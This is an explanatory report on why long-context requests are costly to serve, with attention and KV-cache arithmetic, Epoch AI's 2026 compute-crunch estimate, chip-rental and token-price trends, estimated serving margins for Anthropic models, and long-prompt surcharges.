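# Economic limits on AI progress from long-context costs and data-centre growth

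## Why long contexts are expensive to serve

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Companies run these models on specialised chips in data centres. Engineers call this serving, or inference, to distinguish it from training, which produces the model. Each request costs money to serve, and the cost depends heavily on how much text the request contains.

Models process text as tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words. The context is all the tokens a model can draw on when it produces the next one: the instructions, any documents, the earlier conversation and the answer so far. The context window is the maximum the model allows. *SnowballCost* (Feng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the largest windows on offer have grown more than tenfold since 2023. Leading models now accept a million tokens. *Is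 a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the average request from a coding agent at around 25,000 tokens of input and notes that coding sessions can easily reach several hundred thousand.

The chips, memory and electricity for this work are all in limited supply. If the more capable uses of AI need long contexts, and long contexts use up these scarce resources, cost could hold back progress even while the research goes well.

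### What happens to a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the token's internal representation by large tables of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are fixed after training and are the same for every user. The layer also performs attention, which compares each token with the earlier ones. To do this, it computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, key and value. It matches the current token's query against the key of every earlier token to get a score, then blends the earlier tokens' values in proportion to their scores. Each layer runs many such comparisons, called heads, in parallel.

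Attention takes more computation per token as the context grows, because each additional token adds one more key to match and one more value to blend. The computation for multiplying a token's activations by the model's weights is the same at position 10 as at position 900,000.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same once the model has computed them, so the serving software stores them in a KV cache. Without this cache, as imec's *What is your GPU* explains, the model would have to reprocess the whole growing context for every new token.

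Serving a request has two phases. In prefill, the model processes many input tokens in parallel and fills the cache. In decode, it writes the output one or a few tokens at a time and reads the cache again at every step. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares prefill to training, since both give a chip plenty of arithmetic to do at once. Decode gives the chip much less to do at once because each token depends on the one before.

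If a request begins with input the system has already processed, such as a codebase or the conversation up to the last reply, the provider can skip the first phase for that input by reusing the saved KV cache. This is called prompt caching, and it lets providers sell repeated input at a discount. It doesn't reduce the work of decode, which still has to read the entire cache for every new token.

### Counting the arithmetic

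The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these per second.) Epoch AI gives the work for one token as the sum of two terms:

- Weights: 2 × active parameters
- Attention: 2 × (key dimension + value dimension) × context length × heads × layers

The 2 in each formula stands for one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are the weights that the model uses for any one token. In many recent models they are a small share of the total, because each layer sends a token through only a few of its many sub-networks, although the machine still has to store every sub-network. The key and value dimensions are how many numbers a key and a value each contain in a single head. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) uses the same attention count in a slightly shorter form, with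 keys and values of equal length.

The developers of the leading closed models do not publish their designs, so this estimate uses Meta's Llama 3 405B, which is old and no longer near the frontier. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists its dimensions. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and 126 layers with 128 attention heads each. Keys and values have 128 numbers per head. The weight work is 2 × 405 billion, or 810 billion operations per token. The attention work is 2 × (128 + 128) × 128 × 126, or about 8.26 million operations per token for each token of context. The two are equal at about position 98,000 (810 billion ÷ 8.26 million). At position one million, attention would take about ten times as much arithmetic as the weights.

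Llama 3.1 405B accepts only 128,000 tokens, as *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) notes, so the million-token figures here are hypothetical. They show what the design would cost at that length.

Prefill does this for every input token. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to and the last has nearly the whole input, so each token attends to half the input on average. Total attention work is therefore 8.26 million times half the square of the input length. An input ten times as long needs a hundred times the attention work but only ten times the weight work. The KV cache also grows tenfold, because each token adds a fixed-size set of keys and values.

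| Input (tokens) | Weight work in prefill (10¹⁵ operations) | Attention work in prefill (10¹⁵ operations) | Shortest prefill time, eight H100 chips | KV cache, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 seconds | 2.6 GB |
| 100,000 | 81 | 41 | 7.6 seconds | 26 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 810 | 4,130 | 5.1 minutes | 260 GB |

The times are based on doing all the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers at the top speed of the H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip, which Erdil puts at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Erdil expects real systems to sustain at most 70% of that speed, which would raise the time in the last row to more than seven minutes.

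For most chat traffic, the quadratic term hardly matters. In the table, attention is 5% of the prefill arithmetic at 10,000 tokens and reaches half only at about 196,000 tokens. This is twice the crossover position because early tokens have fewer tokens to attend to, which lowers attention's share of the total.

### What the cache takes up

Memory runs short sooner. AI chips keep the weights and caches in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast but expensive and consists of stacks of memory dies beside the processor. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM, so a standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB.

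Llama 3 405B has 126 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and for every token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers apiece. That makes 2 × 8 × 128 × 126 = 258,048 numbers per token. At one byte (8 bits) per number, the cache takes about 260 KB per token, so a single request with a million tokens takes about 260 GB, or about 40% of the server's memory.

Meta's model has 128 attention heads but only 8 key-value heads, because each group of sixteen attention heads shares one set of keys and values. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* adopts this method, called grouped-query attention, to speed up inference and shrink the cache. With a separate set for every head, the cache for a million tokens would need more than 4 TB. Later designs such as DeepSeek-V4 compress the cache much further.

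The weights also take up 405 GB in 8-bit storage, which leaves 235 GB for all the users' caches together, enough for about 910,000 tokens. The million-token request therefore does not fit in this server, even with no other users. Storing all the weights in 8 bits is also a generous assumption. Meta's own 8-bit scheme covered most of the parameters in the feed-forward layers but did not convert the attention parameters. At the usual 16 bits, the weights alone exceed the server's memory, and Meta ran that version across two machines.

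A provider can join more chips into a larger scale-up system, which is a group of chips with links fast enough to serve one large model together. An eight-chip server is a small scale-up system, and newer racks hold 72 chips. The whole group needs only one copy of the weights, so a larger system has a larger share of its memory free for caches, but the cache for each token takes as much memory as before.

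### The longer of two times

How fast a machine runs depends on two things that happen at once. The processor does arithmetic, and the memory delivers the numbers to do it on. While the chip computes one layer, it can already load the weights for the next. A step therefore takes about as long as the slower of the two activities:

time per step = the larger of (operations ÷ computing speed) and (bytes read ÷ memory speed)

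Both Erdil and Epoch AI build their cost models on this rule. It is a good guide to which resource runs out first, but it leaves out the time chips spend passing results to each other, which both models add back in some form. Real machines also fall short of both rated speeds.

In prefill, the chips read the weights once to process thousands of input tokens, so arithmetic usually takes longer than reading memory. In decode, reading memory is usually slower. With a single user and 100,000 tokens of context, the Llama server's eight chips must read 405 GB of weights and 26 GB of cache to write one token. At 3.3 TB per second per chip, that takes about 16 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes a tenth of a millisecond, so more than 99% of the processors' capacity is idle.

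The remedy is batching, in which the server reads the weights once per step and uses them to compute the next token for many users. By Erdil's formula, an H100 working in 8-bit numbers on short contexts makes full use of both its memory and its arithmetic at a batch of about 300 users. But users don't share caches, so the server must also fetch each user's entire cache at every step, as the chip designer Reiner Pope explained in a 2026 lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

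Long contexts therefore cost more to serve, because their caches take up more memory and take longer to read. If every user of the Llama server has 8,000 tokens of context, the spare 235 GB holds the caches of 113 users. With 100,000 tokens each, it holds nine. The memory is full in both cases, so a step takes about 24 milliseconds, the time the chips need to read all their memory once. Each step produces one token per user, so the server produces roughly 4,700 tokens per second with the shorter contexts and 370 with the longer ones, at the same hourly cost. Each output token therefore costs about twelve times as much with the longer contexts, before counting the heavier prefill. The ideal batch of 300 would fit only if contexts averaged about 3,000 tokens.

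Adding users does not make the attention part of decode more efficient, because the Llama design performs 32 operations for every byte of cache it reads, whatever the batch size. An H100 could perform about 600 in the time it takes to read that byte. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attention during decode generally has a low and nearly constant ratio of arithmetic to reading, so memory speed limits it on essentially all current chips. Chip development has helped less than one might expect. Ma and Patterson report that the speed of Nvidia's chips at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

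Some models, however, store a compressed cache and do extra arithmetic to use it, and Erdil finds that these can be limited by computing speed rather than memory speed when contexts are long. Epoch AI modelled one of them, the open model Kimi K2.6, on a 72-chip rack, with the prefill of some requests running during idle moments in the decode of others. Arithmetic became the limit at about 869 simultaneous users with 8,000 tokens of input, and at 130 users with 25,000 tokens, because of the quadratic term in attention. Whether computing speed or memory speed runs out first therefore depends on the model's design and on how much of the work is prefill.

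Measurements broadly agree with these calculations. Feng and colleagues ran a small open model, with 7 billion parameters and a million-token window, on four Nvidia A800 chips, and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 1 to 64. Total throughput rose 42-fold with responses of 2,000 tokens but only 22.5-fold with responses of 32,000, because each longer request had a substantial cache of its own to read. For a single request, the cache accounted for about 0.5% of decode time at 5,000 tokens of output, 12% at 131,000 and half at a million.

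In a second test of the memory limit, Feng and colleagues served a 72-billion-parameter model on eight A800s, which had enough free memory for fewer than ten contexts of the full 131,000 tokens. They sent 1,000 requests at once and forced eleven of them to produce very long outputs. The other requests finished in under two minutes. The eleven could not all fit in memory, and they kept the server busy for about three hours, during which output fell from 3,700 tokens per second to 130. Part of that fall came from having so few requests left to share each reading of the weights. Feng and colleagues also set the output lengths by hand and used chips well behind the current generation. Their test concerned long outputs, but a token takes up the same space in the cache whether the user supplied it or the model wrote it.

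### Fu's 2024 analysis

Much of this was already understood by May 2024, when Fu (2024) examined how to make a million tokens of context as cheap to serve as 4,000 in *Challenges in Deploying Long-Context Transformers*. Fu analysed the serving of Yi-34B, then the only open model of its size with a long context window, on a single 80 GB A100. The analysis is theoretical and assumes software that makes full use of the chip.

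Fu found that going from 4,000 to 50,000 tokens of context raised the prefill time from 0.89 to 14.1 seconds. The time to write a 250-token answer rose only from 8.5 to 9.8 seconds, because the 68 GB of weights was still much larger than the 11 GB cache. The number of users the chip could hold fell from about 20 to one. The 20 looks high, since Fu's own formula gives 13 with 12 GB free and 0.91 GB per user. Either way, the longer context cut the number of users per chip by more than 90%, while a user would hardly have noticed the slower decoding.

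Fu also calculated the delay from the obvious workaround, which is to move one user's cache to the server's ordinary memory while that person reads the answer, and load another user's in its place. Each swap took about 1.1 seconds over the link between the two memories. With twenty users taking turns, the swaps added 22 seconds of delay that did not exist at 4,000 tokens.

Fu attributes almost all of the extra cost to the size of the cache. Meeting the target would require compressing a million tokens of cache into about 1 GB, the space that 4,000 tokens took in Yi-34B, without losing information. Fu compared three Nvidia chips, found that the gap between long and short contexts was not closing from one to the next, and concluded that the problem would need new methods because nobody could count on hardware to solve it.

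That conclusion holds for the ratio. A chip with twice the memory and twice the speed makes short and long requests cheaper alike, so the long one still costs the same multiple of the short one. But a user with a large codebase cares more about whether the long request is affordable, and better hardware can make it so without changing the ratio. For AI progress as a whole, too, the question is whether these costs slow gains in capability or whether hardware and methods improve fast enough to prevent that. Costs per token can fall quickly while demand for long contexts grows even faster, and the number of chips in the world limits both.

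## How much long-context work the world's chips could do in 2026

In May 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of how many tokens per second the world's newest AI chips could produce if they all served a single large model. The estimate ranged from 20 billion output tokens per second with short inputs to 500 million with long ones. Demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year and supply less than fourfold, so the article concluded that a "compute crunch" was near or had already begun. Epoch AI says the newsletter series in which the article appeared gives its writers' views, not necessarily the organisation's.

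### How the estimate works

The estimate uses Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was the most capable open model at the time, with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. The model runs on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, which together made up about 40% of the world's AI computing speed. Epoch AI assumes that all of these chips sit in about 48,000 racks of 72 chips each, and that every rack is serving users. Each user must receive at least 35 output tokens per second, a rough guess at the slowest speed people find acceptable.

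Every request in the estimate produces 1,000 tokens of output. The input is 8,000 tokens for general use, 25,000 for an average request from a coding agent, or 128,000 for a long coding session.

The calculation also allows for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. When memory speed is the limit, this triples decode output for a given number of users. It doesn't speed up prefill, so the gain for a whole request is a factor of 1.6 to 2. With speculative decoding, one GB200 rack could in theory generate about 610,000 tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs (the article also gives 640,000), and all the racks together could generate 36 billion per second.

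Real machines are slower, so Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, a model with the same core design. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The 30% looks low partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend passing data to each other. These corrections reduce a GB200 rack's output to about 400,000 tokens per second.

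The fit is uncertain because, before correction, the formulas overestimated the speed of the benchmark runs fivefold on average, though by less in the fastest runs. Even the largest runs used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the headline figures are extrapolated from smaller systems.

| Input per request (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
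| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

### Why output falls fortyfold

The fortyfold fall in the middle column overstates how much long contexts slow the chips, because most of it comes from counting only the output. With an 8,000-token input, the chips process nine tokens for each one they write. With a 128,000-token input, they process 129, or about 14 times as many. The last column counts all these tokens and falls only 2.8-fold. This is the real slowdown per token, and it comes from attention.

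The article is inconsistent about which resource causes that slowdown. It describes long-context requests as more limited by memory speed, but in its formulas arithmetic becomes the limit sooner as inputs grow, because of attention in prefill. The formulas are the better guide, since the published figures come from them. If arithmetic in prefill is the limit, any method that avoids prefill should raise capacity a great deal.

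### Supply and demand

Epoch AI finds that the world's total AI computing speed is growing by a factor of 3.4 a year and total memory bandwidth by a factor of 4.1. In the long run, capacity can grow only as fast as the slower of the two, and Epoch AI's separate projections for short and long requests both grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year. These projections assume that chip sales keep rising at their recent rate and that owners can find the electricity and capital to run the chips they buy.

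Demand is much harder to measure. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its products, and the research newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both counts have been growing about tenfold a year. They are poor measures of how much computing people want, because a token in a search summary from a small model counts the same as a token from a frontier model working through a codebase. They also appear to include input, so attaching a longer document raises the count even if the answer stays the same length. Prices also changed a good deal over the period, so some of the growth may be a response to cheaper tokens.

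If the 5 billion figure includes input, it also implies a more distant shortage than the article suggests. Epoch AI compares it with the output figures and finds enough capacity for short and medium inputs, but the fair comparison would be with the 65 to 180 billion in the last column of the table. The chips in the estimate would then have had 13 to 36 times the throughput the whole world was using. If demand grew tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, that margin would last 2 to 3.5 years.

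A separate calculation starts from the heaviest users, software engineers. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about a million output tokens per person per day, assuming 25 input tokens for every output token. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers said they used AI daily. Epoch AI calculates that if all the daily users matched the Meta or Apple figures, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

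Both ends of that range are unreliable. The $300 is the most that some engineers may spend, not a measure of what they do spend, and Meta is not a typical employer. According to the article, the chips would have difficulty meeting this demand with 128,000-token inputs, at which they can generate only 500 million tokens per second. But the demand figures assume 25,000-token inputs, and at that length the chips can generate 6 billion tokens per second.

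The comparison changes if the estimates of demand and supply both assume the longer input. At the input price implied by the article's conversion, $300 would then buy about 7 million output tokens a day, and Meta's monthly total would contain about 180,000 output tokens per person per day. Worldwide demand would be between 30 million and 1.1 billion output tokens per second, a range that includes the capacity of 500 million. Whether demand for long-context work already exceeded supply therefore depends on whether engineers elsewhere would want an amount closer to Apple's ceiling or to Meta's actual use.

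The number of commits, or saved code changes, on the software platform GitHub offers another hint. In *What next for the compute crunch*, Alderson cites a GitHub executive's figures showing commits growing about 14-fold a year, a rate annualised from only three months in which they roughly doubled. Alderson calls commits a crude proxy, and commit counts don't show how many tokens each commit took.

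### Caching, model size and idle chips

The estimate treats every request as a single turn, so the chips process the whole input from scratch. Coding agents mostly resend the same context at each step, so prompt caching would avoid much of that work. Epoch AI acknowledges this simplification, but its comparison is inconsistent because the capacity figures assume no caching, while the conversion of Apple's $300 into tokens prices 80% of the input at the cached rate.

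In an extreme case, the 48,000 racks would write about 5 billion tokens per second in total, ten times the published figure. Kimi K2.6 needs about 35 KB of cache per token by the article's figures, or 4.5 GB for a 128,000-token context. A GB200 rack has room for almost 2,900 such caches beside the weights. Reading all of the rack's memory at 30% of rated speed takes about 83 milliseconds, including the fixed delay, and speculative decoding produces roughly three tokens per user from each reading. Every user would therefore receive about 36 tokens per second, just above the required minimum. The 5 billion total is an upper bound because it leaves out the new input that arrives at each step and the work of storing caches while an agent waits for a tool to finish. The total for real agents would fall between 500 million and 5 billion tokens per second.

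The leading closed models, however, are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, which would reduce the number of tokens the chips could produce. Their developers don't disclose sizes, so Epoch AI guesses from prices. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for output from GPT-5.5, its leading model that spring, as Moonshot charged for output from Kimi K2.6. If OpenAI keeps a gross margin of 50% and Moonshot sells close to cost, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much per token to serve, and the same chips would produce about a quarter as many tokens. Both margins are guesses, so this estimate could be far off.

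Holding the model fixed also leaves out improvement over time. Kimi K2.6 scored about as well on Epoch AI's index of model capability as GPT-5 had in August 2025. Once a model that needs less compute can do a job, the same chips can do more of that job, even if they can't produce more tokens from the older model. The article leaves this out of its numbers. It notes that better models could raise demand for large models by attracting new uses, or lower it as small models take over old ones. It expects ordinary users to keep today's capabilities through smaller models, while the largest models are used for work that justifies a high price.

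The estimate also leaves out the other 60% of the world's AI computing speed, which includes older Nvidia chips and those of other makers. It assumes that every GB200 and GB300 is serving users, although developers need many of them for training and research, and some of the chips sold by the end of 2025 may not yet have been running. The article appears not to have been revised since May, but in September Epoch AI launched estimates of how five leading developers divide their computing between research, training and inference (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), which is the information needed to correct the assumption that every chip serves users.

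### Whether the shortage arrived

A shortage of computing did arrive, but it was under way before the article came out, and by late November 2026 it was easing.

The clearest early evidence is the price of renting chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from April 2026, reports that the hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most of the industry had expected this older chip's rent to fall as newer chips arrived. Providers had no chips left to rent on demand, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or the similar H200s, half the providers it asked had sold out. SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it sees the market closely but has a commercial interest in it.

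Long contexts were probably only part of the cause. SemiAnalysis identifies coding agents as the most visible source of new demand, but also cites image and video generation and AI companies spending newly raised money. On the supply side, a jump in memory prices made servers more expensive and led some operators to delay or abandon new clusters.

Usage limits are less consistent evidence of a shortage. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that in the spring, developers took new rate limits and blocks on third-party tools as signs of one. Anthropic cut quotas at peak hours and encouraged people to work at other times. But in July, OpenAI gave users of Codex, its coding agent, a fresh weekly quota six times in two weeks, according to Woolf's *What's the deal with all the random weekly quota resets for agents* (2026). Companies often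 grant such resets to make up for technical faults, but six in two weeks would be odd for a company with no spare capacity. OpenAI also dropped its five-hour cap that summer but restored it for some subscribers in late August, according to The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026).

Codex users began to reach their limits sooner again in November, this time because OpenAI corrected a billing error that had undercounted the usage from some requests (Gupta, 2026, *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*). Such limits depend on pricing, competition and software faults as well as the supply of chips, so on their own they are weak evidence of a chip shortage.

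Rents stayed high into the autumn, though measures differ on how high. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the transaction price for an H100 was $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53. Neither figure is directly comparable with the $2.35 in March, which came from a survey of one-year contracts.

The chip rental market then weakened. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, collects the evidence from other outlets' reports. SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic and Google, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, from at least $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. In an index of actual rental deals, rents for the B300, another Blackwell chip, had fallen 24% since mid-October. B200 rents had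 fallen about 9% since early November but were still 48% higher than in late August.

There were also signs of surplus equipment. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply", and brokers told the outlet in *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* that some AI startups had rented more than they needed. A few weeks of falling rents are evidence against demand steadily outgrowing supply, though they do not establish a lasting glut.

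The only newer token count is for Google's traffic from developers, which reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the autumn, up 40% in three months (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Four such quarters would multiply that traffic by about 3.8, which is far short of tenfold and close to the 3.4-fold growth in supply. This figure covers one quarter at one company and leaves out Google's own products, so it doesn't show how fast total demand grew.

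The prediction about prices has fared worst. Epoch AI expected a shortage to make tokens from large models more expensive. Instead, token prices fell sharply over the year while chip rents rose, according to Phillips (2026) in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. Phillips attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's own token prices fell by about half between late August and late November, according to Parekh. In the price war, developers may have absorbed part of the higher cost of chips, so low token prices do not prove that computing was plentiful. Customers used far more tokens without a matching rise in spending. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most were also slowing their spending the most, because a fairly cheap model can now do much of the work.

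## What a million-token context costs and what it sells for

Token prices fell during 2026 while chip rents rose, so either developers found cheaper ways to serve their models or they gave up profit. We can't tell which without knowing what a token costs to produce. Developers publish the per-token prices of their APIs, which let customers' software send requests to the models, but they don't publish their costs, so outside estimates have to start with guesses about the models and the chips.

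### Estimating the cost

The estimate below is for Claude Mythos 5, a large model that Anthropic offers only to some customers. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists it at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 1.3 trillion | Guess from Anthropic's probable training compute |
| Total parameters | 10 trillion, at one byte each | Guess |
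| KV cache per token | 230 KB | Guess from the designs of open models |
| Hardware | Racks of 72 GB300 chips | Guess |
| Speed of one chip | 5 × 10¹⁵ operations and 8 TB of memory reads per second | Rated figures |
| Share of rated speed achieved | 60% for arithmetic, 70% for memory | Assumption |
| Average context per request | 500,000 tokens | Assumption |
| Output tokens per pass | 3, with a form of speculative decoding | Assumption |
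| Chip rent | $3.30 per hour | Estimate from multi-year contracts in late 2025 |

The estimate of 1.3 trillion active parameters assumes that Anthropic trained Mythos 5 in late 2025 on the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s, and chose the model size that makes the best use of that much computing power. Mythos 5 would then have about forty times the active parameters of Kimi K2.6. Developers often train a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to serve. If Anthropic did that, its real costs are lower than this estimate implies.

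The cache figure comes from a rule of thumb that the bytes of cache per token are proportional to the square root of the number of active parameters. The multiplier is 0.4 for Llama 3 405B and about 0.02 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which compresses its cache heavily. The estimate uses 0.2.

Processing each input token takes two operations per active parameter, so a million tokens take 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. One GB300 running at 60% of its rated speed can do this in about 870 seconds, or 0.24 chip-hours.

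Memory speed limits output. A rack has about 21 TB of HBM, and the weights fill roughly half of it. A 500,000-token request has a 115 GB cache, so the other half holds 87 requests. Each pass reads the weights once for all 87, which is 115 GB per request. Adding the request's own cache brings the total to 230 GB. At three tokens per pass, a million output tokens take about 333,000 passes and 77 million GB of reading, which would take one chip 3.8 hours.

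At $3.30 per chip-hour, a million input tokens cost $0.79 and a million output tokens cost $12.50. Anthropic charges about 13 times the estimated cost for input and 4 times for output.

### Why output costs 16 times as much as input

A GB300 can perform 625 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. In this estimate, an input token needs 2.6 trillion operations and an output token needs 77 billion bytes of reading, which is 34 input operations per output byte. The output token therefore takes about 18 times as long as the input token (625 / 34), or 16 times once the estimate allows for memory running closer to its rated speed than arithmetic does.

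Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all charge only five times as much for output as for input. This may be because most requests are much shorter than 500,000 tokens. If they averaged 160,000, about three times as many would fit in the rack, and output would cost about five times as much as input to produce. The developers have not explained their ratio, so the match may be a coincidence.

The lower markup on output reduces the overall margin only slightly because customers buy so little output. On OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many developers' models, 98 to 99% of the tokens for several leading models are input. Most of that input is already in a cache, and Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price to reuse cached input with Mythos 5.

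Suppose 98% of a customer's million tokens are input, and 80% of that input comes from the cache. The customer pays $1.96 for the fresh input, $0.78 for the cached input and $1.00 for the output, or $3.74 in all. If reusing the cache costs nothing, Anthropic's cost is about $0.16 for the fresh input and $0.25 for the output. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving, is 89%. With 95% of the input cached, it is 88%.

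The same method gives a margin of 83 to 84% for Claude Opus 4.8, which sells for half as much. That estimate assumes a model with 650 billion active parameters and 3 trillion in total, running on Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, with costs of $0.57 and $9.00. The parameter counts are a guess based on Opus 4.8 having the same design as Opus 4. It may not have, because Anthropic charged only a third as much for Opus 4.5 and its successors, and later changed how the models split text into tokens. Either change could mean a new and smaller model. With 400 billion active parameters, the margin would be 87 to 89%.

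### What would change the estimate

The estimate for Mythos 5 leaves out the computation for attention during prefill, which is large at these context lengths. If Mythos 5 needed as much computation for attention as Llama 3 405B, a token preceded by 500,000 others would take 4.1 trillion operations for attention on top of the 2.6 trillion for the weights. Input would then cost $2.05 per million tokens, and output would cost only six times as much.

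The assumed memory speed, 70% of the rated figure, may also be too high, since Epoch AI's fit to benchmark runs gave 30%. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the margin when 80 to 95% of the input is cached.

| Change | Cost of a million input tokens | Cost of a million output tokens | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.79 | $12.50 | 88–89% |
| Attention arithmetic as in Llama 3 405B | $2.05 | $12.50 | 83–85% |
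| Cache per token twice as large | $0.79 | $25 | 78–82% |
| Memory at 30% of rated speed | $0.79 | $29 | 74–80% |
| Chips at $10 per hour | $2.41 | $38 | 64–67% |

The size of the cache is the most important guess about the model itself. Doubling it would make the cache as large as Llama's, relative to the size of the model. A cache as compact as DeepSeek's would bring the cost of output below $2.

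Chip rent can change the margin more because every cost scales with it. Rents on three-year contracts have risen to about $3.96 an hour, which lowers the margin by only about two points. But SpaceX charged at least $10 an hour for small clusters even after its price cut in the autumn. With the corrections for attention and memory speed, the margin would be 72 to 74% at the original rent, but only 14 to 20% if Anthropic paid $10 an hour for every chip. Anthropic presumably pays less than that for most of its chips.

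Treating cached input as free also understates the cost. A million-token cache takes up 230 GB, four fifths of one GB300's memory, so keeping it there for an hour would cost about $2.60. Providers can move idle caches to cheaper memory, but that still costs money. Google charges separately for storage, at $4.50 per million tokens per hour for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Anthropic has also cut the price of cached input since it launched Mythos 5. For the newer Fable 5.1, cached input costs 2.5% of the input price, or $0.25 per million tokens instead of $1 (Anthropic, *Pricing*, as of October 2026). If Fable 5.1 costs as much to serve as Mythos 5 is estimated to, its margin is 83 to 87%.

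SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* gives similar margins. It puts large AI developers' margins on serving at over 70%, up from under 40% a few months earlier, even though the average price per token had fallen sharply. It attributes the rise mainly to newer chips, whose output grew by more than their price. SemiAnalysis reportedly put Anthropic's margins higher still, at above 80% for Opus 4.8 in June 2026 and above 85% for the whole API in July.

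These figures are also estimates, not company accounts, and SemiAnalysis sells the model behind them. Anyone outside Anthropic has to guess what it pays for chips, and of all the assumptions, that one could lower the estimated margin the most. Still, both sets of figures suggest that prices fell up to mid-2026 because tokens became cheaper to produce, not because developers accepted thinner margins.

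### Surcharges on long requests

Output tokens cost more to generate when the context is longer, which a flat price per token doesn't reflect. In the rack described above, output would cost about $8.80 per million tokens for a request with 200,000 tokens of context and $18.80 for one with a million. The cost rises smoothly with context length. Some developers approximate this increase with two prices, a normal one and a higher one above a threshold.

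Google has charged more for long prompts since the Gemini 1.5 models of 2024. It doubled the input price of Gemini 1.5 Flash, from $0.075 to $0.15 per million tokens, for prompts above 128,000 tokens. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the input price doubled from $1.25 to $2.50 for prompts above 200,000 tokens, according to Google's *Gemini Developer API Pricing*. Google kept that threshold for Gemini 3.1 Pro, raising the price above it from $2 to $4 for input and from $12 to $18 for output. By August 2026, Google was charging a single rate for its smaller Flash models, whatever the prompt length.

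Google then dropped the surcharge from its flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, which it released to all users on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), a guide from Puter, a company that sells developer tools, gives one rate for prompts of any length. That rate was $2 for input and $10 for output at first, then doubled to $4 and $20 on 1 December (Faisal, *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*, 2026). Users with short prompts now pay the same input price that Google charged for long prompts on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

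Anthropic did the opposite and cut the price of long requests to its normal rate. In October 2025, it charged $6 for input and $22.50 for output on Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 when a request had more than 200,000 input tokens, and $3 and $15 otherwise. The higher prices applied to the whole request, and cached tokens counted towards the threshold. The Decoder's *Anthropic drops the surcharge for million-token context windows* reports that Anthropic ended this policy for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and AI Productivity's *Claude's 1 Million Token Context Window Goes GA at Standard Pricing* dates the change to 13 March 2026. Later Claude models with a million-token window have no surcharge either.

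A request with 900,000 fresh input tokens cost $5.40 on Sonnet 4.5 in October 2025 and $1.80 on Sonnet 5.5 a year later. The comparison is inexact because Anthropic changed how its models split text, so the same document may now contain a different number of tokens.

OpenAI added a surcharge for long contexts at about the time Anthropic dropped its own. *OpenAI API Pricing*, from the price-comparison site ModelPricing, lists a flat price for GPT-5 but two prices for GPT-5.4. Above 272,000 tokens, the GPT-5.4 input price rises from $2.50 to $5 and the output price from $15 to $22.50. A copy of OpenAI's *API Pricing* from April 2026 likewise limits the normal GPT-5.4 rates to contexts under 270,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same rule. If a request has more than 272,000 input tokens, all of its input and cached input is charged at twice the normal rates and all of its output at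 1.5 times the normal rate.

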